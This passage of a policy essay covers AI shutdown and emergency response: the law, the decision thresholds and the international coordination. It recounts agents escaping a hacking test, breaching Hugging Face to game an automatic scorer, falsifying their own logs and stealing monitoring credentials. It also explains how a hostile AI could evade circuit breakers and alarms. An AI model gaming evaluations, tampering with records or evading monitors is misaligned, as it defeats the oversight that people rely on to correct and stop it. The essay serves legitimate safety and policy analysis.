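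Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. But Hugging Face knew only that its attacker was an autonomous AI system, not which model was involved. It suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model.

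The two companies found the answer when they compared evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that the same storage account had turned up in its own investigation. Sharing this evidence was easy because the companies were on good terms and one of them had disclosed the incident publicly. Companies in rival countries might not have contacted each other. Attribution has also caused problems in exercises.

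The agents' motive took even longer to establish. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. OpenAI then brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents could already produce answers. They had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The groups counted 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors see, but people investigating a more capable system could not assume that its logs were intact.

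Events after the alert, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, are just as relevant to a response plan. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Responders removed that account and 21 others in the first hours of 20 July.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym test and cut its research systems' network access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the family. OpenAI thus needed nine days to find every version in use. It owned the machines, had full authority over them and wanted to cooperate, and responders to a hostile system would have none of these advantages.

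OpenAI has since changed the default. Its monitoring system now reads the models' written reasoning, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when something concerning appears. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

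This is an improvement, but the estimate comes from a system that OpenAI improved after learning what to look for. The agents also described their deceptions openly in their reasoning, which a hostile superintelligence might not do. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, about six actions a minute, agents could take some 350 more actions in the hour before anyone had to pause them.

The frameworks would rate this breach differently. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a deviation, their mildest category, because the damage seems far below the level at which US agencies treat an event as national. On Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' scale, its origin in a research environment fits Level 1, but the concealment and measurable harm point to Level 4. Gruetzemacher would put it in the lowest of his three classes, since the companies could deal with it themselves. The first scale measures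 damage, the second evidence, and the third the resources needed to respond, so a government that adopted only one could easily misread an alarm expressed in another.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher classifies incidents by how much critical infrastructure responders would have to disrupt. A Class 0 incident requires disrupting no more than a single data centre. A Class 1 incident justifies serious restrictions on data centres, networks or robots. A Class 2 incident justifies a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure.

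| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the rogue AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying compute, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns of AI systems by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on compute |
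| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries, disconnecting infrastructure at borders |

A Class 1 response works only if the rogue AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher warns that responders must check this, because a sophisticated system may have moved onto consumer devices. Otherwise, they could shut down a large part of a country's data centres and leave the system running elsewhere.

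A Class 2 shutdown could harm billions of people by cutting off medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future, and says it should need approval at the highest political level. He also suggests that the plan may need to default to a Class 2 shutdown, without further orders, if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. This would keep a rogue AI from blocking the response by cutting communications. But a solar storm or a badly tested software update can also cut communications, and the default would then cause a catastrophic shutdown when there was no AI emergency.

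### Circuit breakers for accidents, a ladder for adversaries

Circuit breakers suit dangers that come from speed because they act before anyone has worked out the cause. US stock exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to think before falling prices cause more selling. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, known as a scram, inserts control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction once instrument readings pass a set limit.

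Disconnecting AI systems from each other does the same for an accidental loss of control. Operators can then investigate and restart the systems in a restricted "safe mode". Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for single companies, for countries and for the world. These range from limits on how fast an agent may make decisions to AI shutdowns that several governments have agreed on in advance. If a breaker fails, the systems should end up disconnected.

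Exchanges and reactors have an agreed quantity to measure, but no single measurement shows that people are losing control of an AI system. AI companies can still build narrow triggers, such as one that halts a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission. A trigger like this on OpenAI's training runs in May might have prevented the breach. Circuit breakers would do little about a society's growing dependence on AI, which develops over years with no sudden event to trip them.

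An adversary would defeat a simple breaker in other ways. A hostile AI that knew the limit could deliberately stay just below it, which a falling market doesn't do. The AI could also trip the breaker on purpose, to disable the systems that defenders rely on. And if operators reset the breaker quickly, as the design intends, they would give the AI back everything it had lost.

Gruetzemacher therefore prefers an escalation ladder for adversaries, which keeps measures in force until responders have checked that they worked. He takes the idea from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. In their work, the steps served partly to show resolve and leave an opponent a way out. Against an AI, the steps mainly keep the response in proportion to the threat.

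Escalating step by step has its own weakness, because an adversary that can see the next step can prepare for it. If responders isolate one data centre, wait a day for the results and then ask for permission to close ten more, the AI has had a day to move elsewhere. A usable plan would therefore let officials skip steps when the evidence is strong, and have the next measure ready before they take the current one.

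Accidents and attacks can look alike at first, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't give responders a way to tell them apart. The Hugging Face breach shows the difficulty, since hundreds of agents coordinated, evaded restrictions and hid their tracks, apparently to pass a test. Responders should probably let the circuit breaker act first, because it works quickly and is easy to undo, and then treat the incident as adversarial until someone has shown otherwise. A drop in suspicious activity would not be enough reason to reset the breaker.

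### How probable an emergency has to be

Gruetzemacher proposes a rough threshold for each class, which is met when the incident would do about as much damage as the response. This works if officials know how bad the incident will become and that the response will succeed. They would usually know neither, so a usable threshold has to include probabilities.

Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss if nobody acts, *e* the share of that loss that a measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. Acting is better than doing nothing, on average, if

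*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss would be 100 trillion dollars and that a measure would prevent half of it. If the measure costs 1 trillion dollars, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%. If it costs 20 trillion, the threshold is 20 / (0.5 × 100) = 40%. Officials could therefore justify the cheaper measure even if they thought the alarm was very probably false, but the expensive one would require a nearly even chance that the alarm was real.

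Under the formula, acting sooner and preparing in advance both lower the thresholds. If officials wait until the measures would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the thresholds double to 4% and 80%. If generators and food stocks reduce the cost of the expensive measure from 20 trillion dollars to 5 trillion, its original threshold falls from 40% to 10%.

Officials then need to estimate *p*, and even after an excellent alarm goes off, the estimate is lower than most people expect. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real emergency, and the alarm goes off in 99% of real emergencies and 1% of other cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also goes off in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are therefore real.

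In this example the alarm justifies the 1-trillion-dollar measure but not the 20-trillion-dollar one, so the best response is to take the cheaper measure at once and look for more evidence. A second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first alarm's.

Real monitoring is much weaker than this. Axios's report on kill switches describes a trial in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight. If an alarm detected 50% of real emergencies and still had only 1% false positives, the probability of an emergency when it went off would be about 5%, which is still above the lower threshold. If it stayed silent, the probability would fall only from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000.

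The result depends even more on the one-in-1,000 starting rate, and nobody knows the true rate. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no historical rate to use. With the 99% alarm, a starting rate of one in 100 makes the probability 50%, which is high enough to justify both measures. A starting rate of one in 100,000 makes it about 0.1%, which is too low to justify either. Two officials who agree on the alarm's accuracy could therefore reach opposite decisions because they started from different guesses.

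The simple rule also compares each measure only with doing nothing. Suppose the 20-trillion-dollar measure would prevent 90% of the loss, not 50%. The rule would then set its threshold at 20 / (0.9 × 100), or about 22%. But officials could choose the cheaper measure instead, so they should ask whether preventing an extra 40% of the loss is worth an extra 19 trillion dollars. It is only if *p* exceeds 19 / (0.4 × 100), or 47.5%. Each step of an escalation ladder needs the same comparison with the step below it.

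An adversary could also change how accurate the alarm is. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring sensors, and a hostile system with such access might silence an alarm or set off so many false ones that people stopped responding. Even without an adversary, the 99% alarm would produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms would make people doubt that loss of control is a serious threat. The rule ignores the effect of a false alarm on later responses because it treats each alarm as a separate decision.

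A total in dollars also doesn't show who is harmed. Patients on ventilators might die in a power cut that protects people in another country, and many people would object to cutting the power even if the total benefit exceeded the total cost.

The hardest number to choose is the loss. If officials valued human extinction at 10,000 trillion dollars instead of 100 trillion, the threshold for the 20-trillion-dollar measure at 50% effectiveness would fall from 40% to 0.4%, and one alarm at 9% would be more than enough to justify shutting down the power. With a high enough value, almost any suspicion would justify almost any measure, including one that killed millions of people by mistake. Some people will accept this, and others will take it as a reason to distrust the formula for extreme losses. A government should decide between these views before an alarm goes off, because better monitoring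 won't settle the question.

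## Who may order a shutdown within a country

A company can stop a model on its own machines without asking anyone, as OpenAI did in July 2026. A government needs legal authority to order a shutdown when the company refuses, hesitates or disputes the facts. A complete law specifies what triggers this power, which official decides, what that official may order, who must obey, how the people affected can challenge the order, and when the order ends. If the law leaves one of these out, people will have to argue about it during the emergency.

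### A shutdown without a shutdown law

The US government has already made a company switch off leading AI models, apparently under a law written for another purpose. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026. Citing national security, the department ordered the company to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

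The dispute was about misuse, and neither model had escaped. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The government had sent such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. No court ruled on it, because Anthropic chose to cooperate.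 According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

A government can therefore get a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours, if the company obeys. A company that thought its survival was at stake might go to court instead, and it would have a reasonable case. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government had no proportionate remedy, so a dispute about one model's safeguards ended in an 18-day shutdown of two models.

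### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, would create a power specifically for ordering AI shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July.

The law would cover only companies that meet two financial tests. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. On a strict reading, a company's newest and most capable model would stay outside the law until the January after the model had earned that much. The Department of Homeland Security could probably close this gap, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

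Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars in economic damage.
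- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. The definition of loss of control is especially broad. CSIRO's gym-booking agent, which cancelled a stranger's reservation, might well meet it if the agent ran on a covered model. But the secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after determining that an incident had occurred. Strong evidence that a model was about to escape would not be enough, unless the model had already hidden something or resisted control.

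The secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could veto an order. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The department would also have to consider a graduated scheme in which a company might first slow the model down or give it fewer chips, then disable one of its capabilities, and only then suspend it or shut it down. Services that depend on the model could move to a backup or an earlier version.

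The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu notes that officials would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then verify its compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order.

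Fines would be up to 2 million dollars a day for ordinary violations and up to 20 million for defying an emergency order. At the higher maximum, a company that earned 500 million dollars a year from its model would lose that sum in 25 days. But a company that earned 20 billion would take in about 55 million dollars a day, and might find the fine cheaper than the shutdown. The threat of a court injunction would probably matter more to a company of that size. The bill provides for injunctions indirectly, by letting the secretary refer a case to the attorney general.

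### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) repeats the concern that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". This seems unfair, because the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The early date may also explain why the bill is so poorly suited to the breach.

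The agents' behaviour matches the bill's triggers well, since they pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. But a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during OpenAI's own test of hacking skills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such a case.

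A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live systems were not one. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that "other structured testing" is not limited to controlled environments, and that the agents were still trying to pass the test. The government's reading seems better, but nobody would want to wait for a court to confirm it while the agents were still running.

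The revenue test would have been a bigger obstacle. One of the two models was an internal research model with no customers. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost certainly did not earn 500 million dollars in 2025, because it was newer than GPT-5.5, which Rozenshtein describes as OpenAI's flagship in mid-June 2026. The bill probably would not have covered the breach unless the department had already changed the definitions.

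A shutdown order would have added little anyway, since OpenAI began shutting its models down as soon as it understood what had happened. An earlier report might have helped more. If the 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the two incidents, the report would have been due on 4 August, after the company had found the last version of the model. But an OpenAI team had seen agents online without permission around 26 May, and a report on that would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. To get such reports, Congress would have to cover models that companies use only internally, and exempt a test only while it stays inside its environment.

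### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9925, explicitly covers internal use. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Most of it concerns audits and transparency, but one section would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of their revenue.

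A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. So the department could have stopped OpenAI's test while it was running, but only if it found that the test could lead to harm on that scale, which is far more than the breach itself caused.

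| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Not covered | Covered |
| End date | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 days for a final one (renewable) |
| First appeal | To the secretary, within 48 hours | Hearing, if the company applies within 10 days |
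| Penalty for defying an order | Up to 20 million dollars a day | Up to 10 million dollars a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and could skip the usual warning to the company if there was no time. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would be useful in a case like OpenAI's, where the company needed nine days to find every version in use.

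These safeguards are much better than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company could therefore lose a model for up to 45 days before a judge examined the evidence. By comparison, the June shutdown lasted only 18 days.

The act would also be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would probably have barred the June order, if the order was issued because of such a risk. But it could also slow the response to a real emergency. If officials cut off a developer's data centre to stop a dangerous model, the company could argue that only the commerce secretary had the right to order it.

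Neither bill is law, and each must start again in the new Congress unless it passes by 3 January. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before this Congress ends. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 went to two committees in July. Its original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but no revised bill had followed.

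Other US proposals are at least as far from taking effect. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also mentions a Senate bill, S. 5417, and kill-switch legislation from Representative Thomas Kean. Some Senate Republicans oppose the idea altogether, according to *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to study a kill switch, about two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one (*What is a kill switch*, The Indian Express, 2026).

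### Europe, China and Britain

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider does not comply, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion dollars, the maximum would be 600 million dollars, equal to 30 days of the top fine under the AI Kill Switch Act.

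These are the tools of a product regulator. They can take a model off the European market, but they don't stop a copy running in California. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could therefore have made much the same argument in Brussels as in Washington about its test.

China relies more on general emergency law. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan tells officials to prepare for AI security incidents but does not by itself specify what they may order a developer to do, and the proposals that Zhang and colleagues build on it are about prevention. The clearest power to intervene is in China's Cybersecurity Law, which lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, to deal with a major threat to public security. The trigger is broad and there is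 no fixed end date, so officials could probably use this power in an AI emergency without any new law.

Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls Britain's grounds for ordering a shutdown "muddled and fragmented". The Export Control Act 2002 might cover AI, but it is mainly meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, so it is of little help against a system running inside it. One member of parliament has proposed amending a forthcoming law to address the danger of AI escaping human control. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the government rejected calls for a kill switch.

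British ministers can use a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, to make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to energy supplies or communications. An AI emergency could easily meet this test. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days, and they expire after 30 days in any case. Unless officials had prepared the regulations beforehand, they would have to work out during the crisis which companies to give orders to and what to order them to do.

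### The danger of abuse

Whoever can switch off AI systems also has power over the companies that make them and everyone who relies on them. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would give the order, what would be shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that alarm about AI will lead officials, especially the governors of US states, to claim emergency powers before there is an emergency. Many state laws count any man-made event that threatens life or property as a disaster, and let a governor who declares one suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Michigan and Pennsylvania limited their governors' emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but only after the governors had used them. Michigan's supreme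 court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergencies to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

The June order supports this objection better than any hypothetical case. The two sides disagreed about the basic facts. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. The security concern may have been genuine, but outsiders could not tell it from political punishment. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called that month for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

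The AI Kill Switch Act would offer little such protection. A secretary who wanted to hurt a company could probably find an occasion when its model pursued an unintended goal, because models do this fairly often. The shutdown order would then stand until the secretary or a court lifted it, and the bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order.

An outsider might also misuse the mechanism. One critic quoted by Computer Weekly calls a shutdown button at every major AI company a prize for anyone who wants to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1990s US plan for encryption chips whose spare keys the government would hold. The comparison is only partly fair, since the bill would not give the government a key to the companies' systems. Faked orders are a danger, but strong defences exist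 for the narrow task of proving that a shutdown order is genuine.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that companies might treat the legal requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed them. This could happen with any safety rule. It is a reason to set the standard carefully, but hardly a reason to leave companies without a tested way to stop their own models.

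### Safeguards and what they cost

Cato proposes that a state governor should need objective findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company involved, before declaring an AI emergency. Under its proposal, the declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. Cato also recommends that legislatures list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property. It argues that none of these limits would stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis.

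This is doubtful for the independent findings, at least if they must come before a shutdown. Most of the evidence about a rogue AI will be on its developer's systems, and outsiders will need time to understand it. Even OpenAI at first misjudged why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On the first day, the only evidence may be a warning from the developer's own staff, and Cato would not accept that warning as sufficient by itself.

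The FRONTIER Act's two-step process is a better model, though 45 days is too long for the first step. Officials could order a shutdown of a few days on suspicion, but would need independent findings to extend it. A three-day shutdown is far less disruptive than a 90-day one, so weaker evidence can justify it. The shorter period would also limit the harm from a malicious order.

End dates on shutdown orders are risky against a hostile system because an order lapses if nobody renews it, whereas each step of an escalation ladder is meant to last until it has worked. An AI that knew the date could behave well until then, or disrupt the meeting at which officials were supposed to decide on renewal. A law could let a named deputy renew the order once, for a few days, if the responsible officials cannot meet.

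### Systems that no order reaches

All these powers rely on instructing people, and the US bills mainly instruct developers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where instructing developers would not be enough. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm falsified logs so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong.

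The original developer has no control over this agent, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. The firm probably earns too little for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover it. The FRONTIER Act might reach the firm, because its orders also bind anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer, but lawyers could dispute whether it does for weeks. The owner of the data centre could switch the machines off, but neither bill clearly lets the government order the owner to do so.

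Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They criticise current proposals for settling who decides to stop a system but neglecting how anyone would carry out that decision. Feldgoise and colleagues stress that the person who can stop an incident may not be the model's developer. A more useful law would let officials give orders to cloud companies, data centres and network operators as well, and require an up-to-date list of contacts at each.

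Stopping one company's model may not stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", a small program that passes the model its instructions and carries out its actions. If one provider cuts it off, the harness can switch to another provider's model, including a Chinese one. Officials would then have to send orders to every major provider at once, and foreign providers could ignore them.

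Open-weight models are even harder to shut down by order. A government can forbid people to run one, but to enforce the ban it has to find them, and many will be in other countries. A copy on hijacked machines has no operator who could obey an order. Officials could still tell the owners to disconnect those machines if they could identify them.

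## How governments and armed forces could act together

A government that traces copies of a rogue AI to machines in another country can't order anyone there to switch them off. It has to persuade the other government to act, or act there without permission and risk a war. Persuasion takes time, and in the earlier example, where ten copies double every 12 hours, there would be 640 copies after three days spent finding and convincing the right ministry.

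Governments need to agree beforehand on whom to notify and how fast, what evidence to share, who declares an international emergency, when everyone shuts down, how each government checks that the others have done so, and when they may restart. Treaties on nuclear accidents and epidemics offer models for the reporting, but there is no good model for a simultaneous shutdown.

### What nuclear accidents and epidemics teach about reporting

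On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination from outside the plant. It came from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until that evening.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If radiation may endanger people in another country, the state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then keep sending updates on measurements, weather data and the likely cause. Each member names a contact point that others can reach around the clock. But the convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

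In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Wind patterns pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants had had an accident, and no country ever reported a release. The levels in Europe were too low to hurt anyone, so the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident may not have applied. Neighbouring countries still knew that something had happened, because radiation drifts across borders and is easy to measure. Foreign governments have no comparable way to detect a model that escapes its controls inside a company.

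The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005, are more precise. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event may be an international emergency. An event meets that test if at least two of these are true: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO may also follow up reports from other sources, such as journalists, and ask the government concerned to verify them within 24 hours.

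A similar test could work for AI. Officials might ask whether a system is running outside its operator's control, whether it has reached machines abroad, whether it is hiding or resisting removal, and whether it could affect weapons or essential services. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met this test, since the agents had escaped OpenAI's test environment and tried to falsify their records. The deadlines would have to be much shorter than the three days the health rules allow.

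Precise rules haven't ended late reporting. Countries rewrote the International Health Regulations partly because of SARS, which began spreading in southern China in November 2002 but which China didn't report to the WHO until February 2003. With the new rules in force, the WHO learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, not from a formal notification. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January.

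Governments have a reason to delay reporting an escaped model. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. A government that reported an escape could expect other countries to block its AI companies and demand their secrets. An agreement should therefore reward governments for reporting early, with incentives such as technical help and a promise that nobody will use the report as grounds for trade sanctions.

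Companies can also cause delay. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. Australia and the United States are close allies, so distrust between governments can't explain the delay.

### Evidence and declarations

The receiving government needs enough evidence to find the copies on its own territory. Network addresses and stolen credentials are useful and fairly harmless to share. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two incidents through matching credentials. The weights would help more, but sending them to a rival would give away the model.

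Investigators could instead send a hash, a short number computed from the file. Identical files have the same hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A data centre could compare the hash with those of the files it stores. But changing a single bit of the weights produces a different hash, so this method finds only copies that the AI hasn't altered. Against a competent adversary, it would be useful mainly as a first search.

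Someone must then declare an emergency. For epidemics, the WHO's director-general does this after taking advice from a committee of experts. The committee was divided over COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. If an AI's copies doubled in number every 12 hours, they would double 14 times in those seven days. Nobody has the director-general's role for AI. The United Nations Security Council could find a threat to peace and order member states to act, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision.

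Governments could respond more quickly if each named one official, with a deputy, who could declare an emergency under the plan. Nearly all the companies that build the leading models are American or Chinese, so a joint declaration by the American and Chinese officials could activate the international measures. Other countries would resent this, with some reason, and should have their own right to raise the alarm. Measures that cause little disruption, such as closer monitoring and preserving evidence, should begin with the notification, without waiting for a declaration.

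### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the channel isn't limited to superintelligence in the usual sense. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to AI incidents but otherwise agrees with the fact sheet. Both texts also announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

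VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would operate or which agencies would use it. Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed its new name. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan on 10 November.

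Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for better coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel or military AI. The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how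 it would work in practice.

The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armed forces use AI. Even if both governments keep to it, it does not cover what to do about a system that has escaped. Nothing made public at the meeting defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or committed either side to switching anything off. A new US rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect the same day. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* calls Trump's concrete gains few.

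| | Nuclear accidents | Epidemics | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
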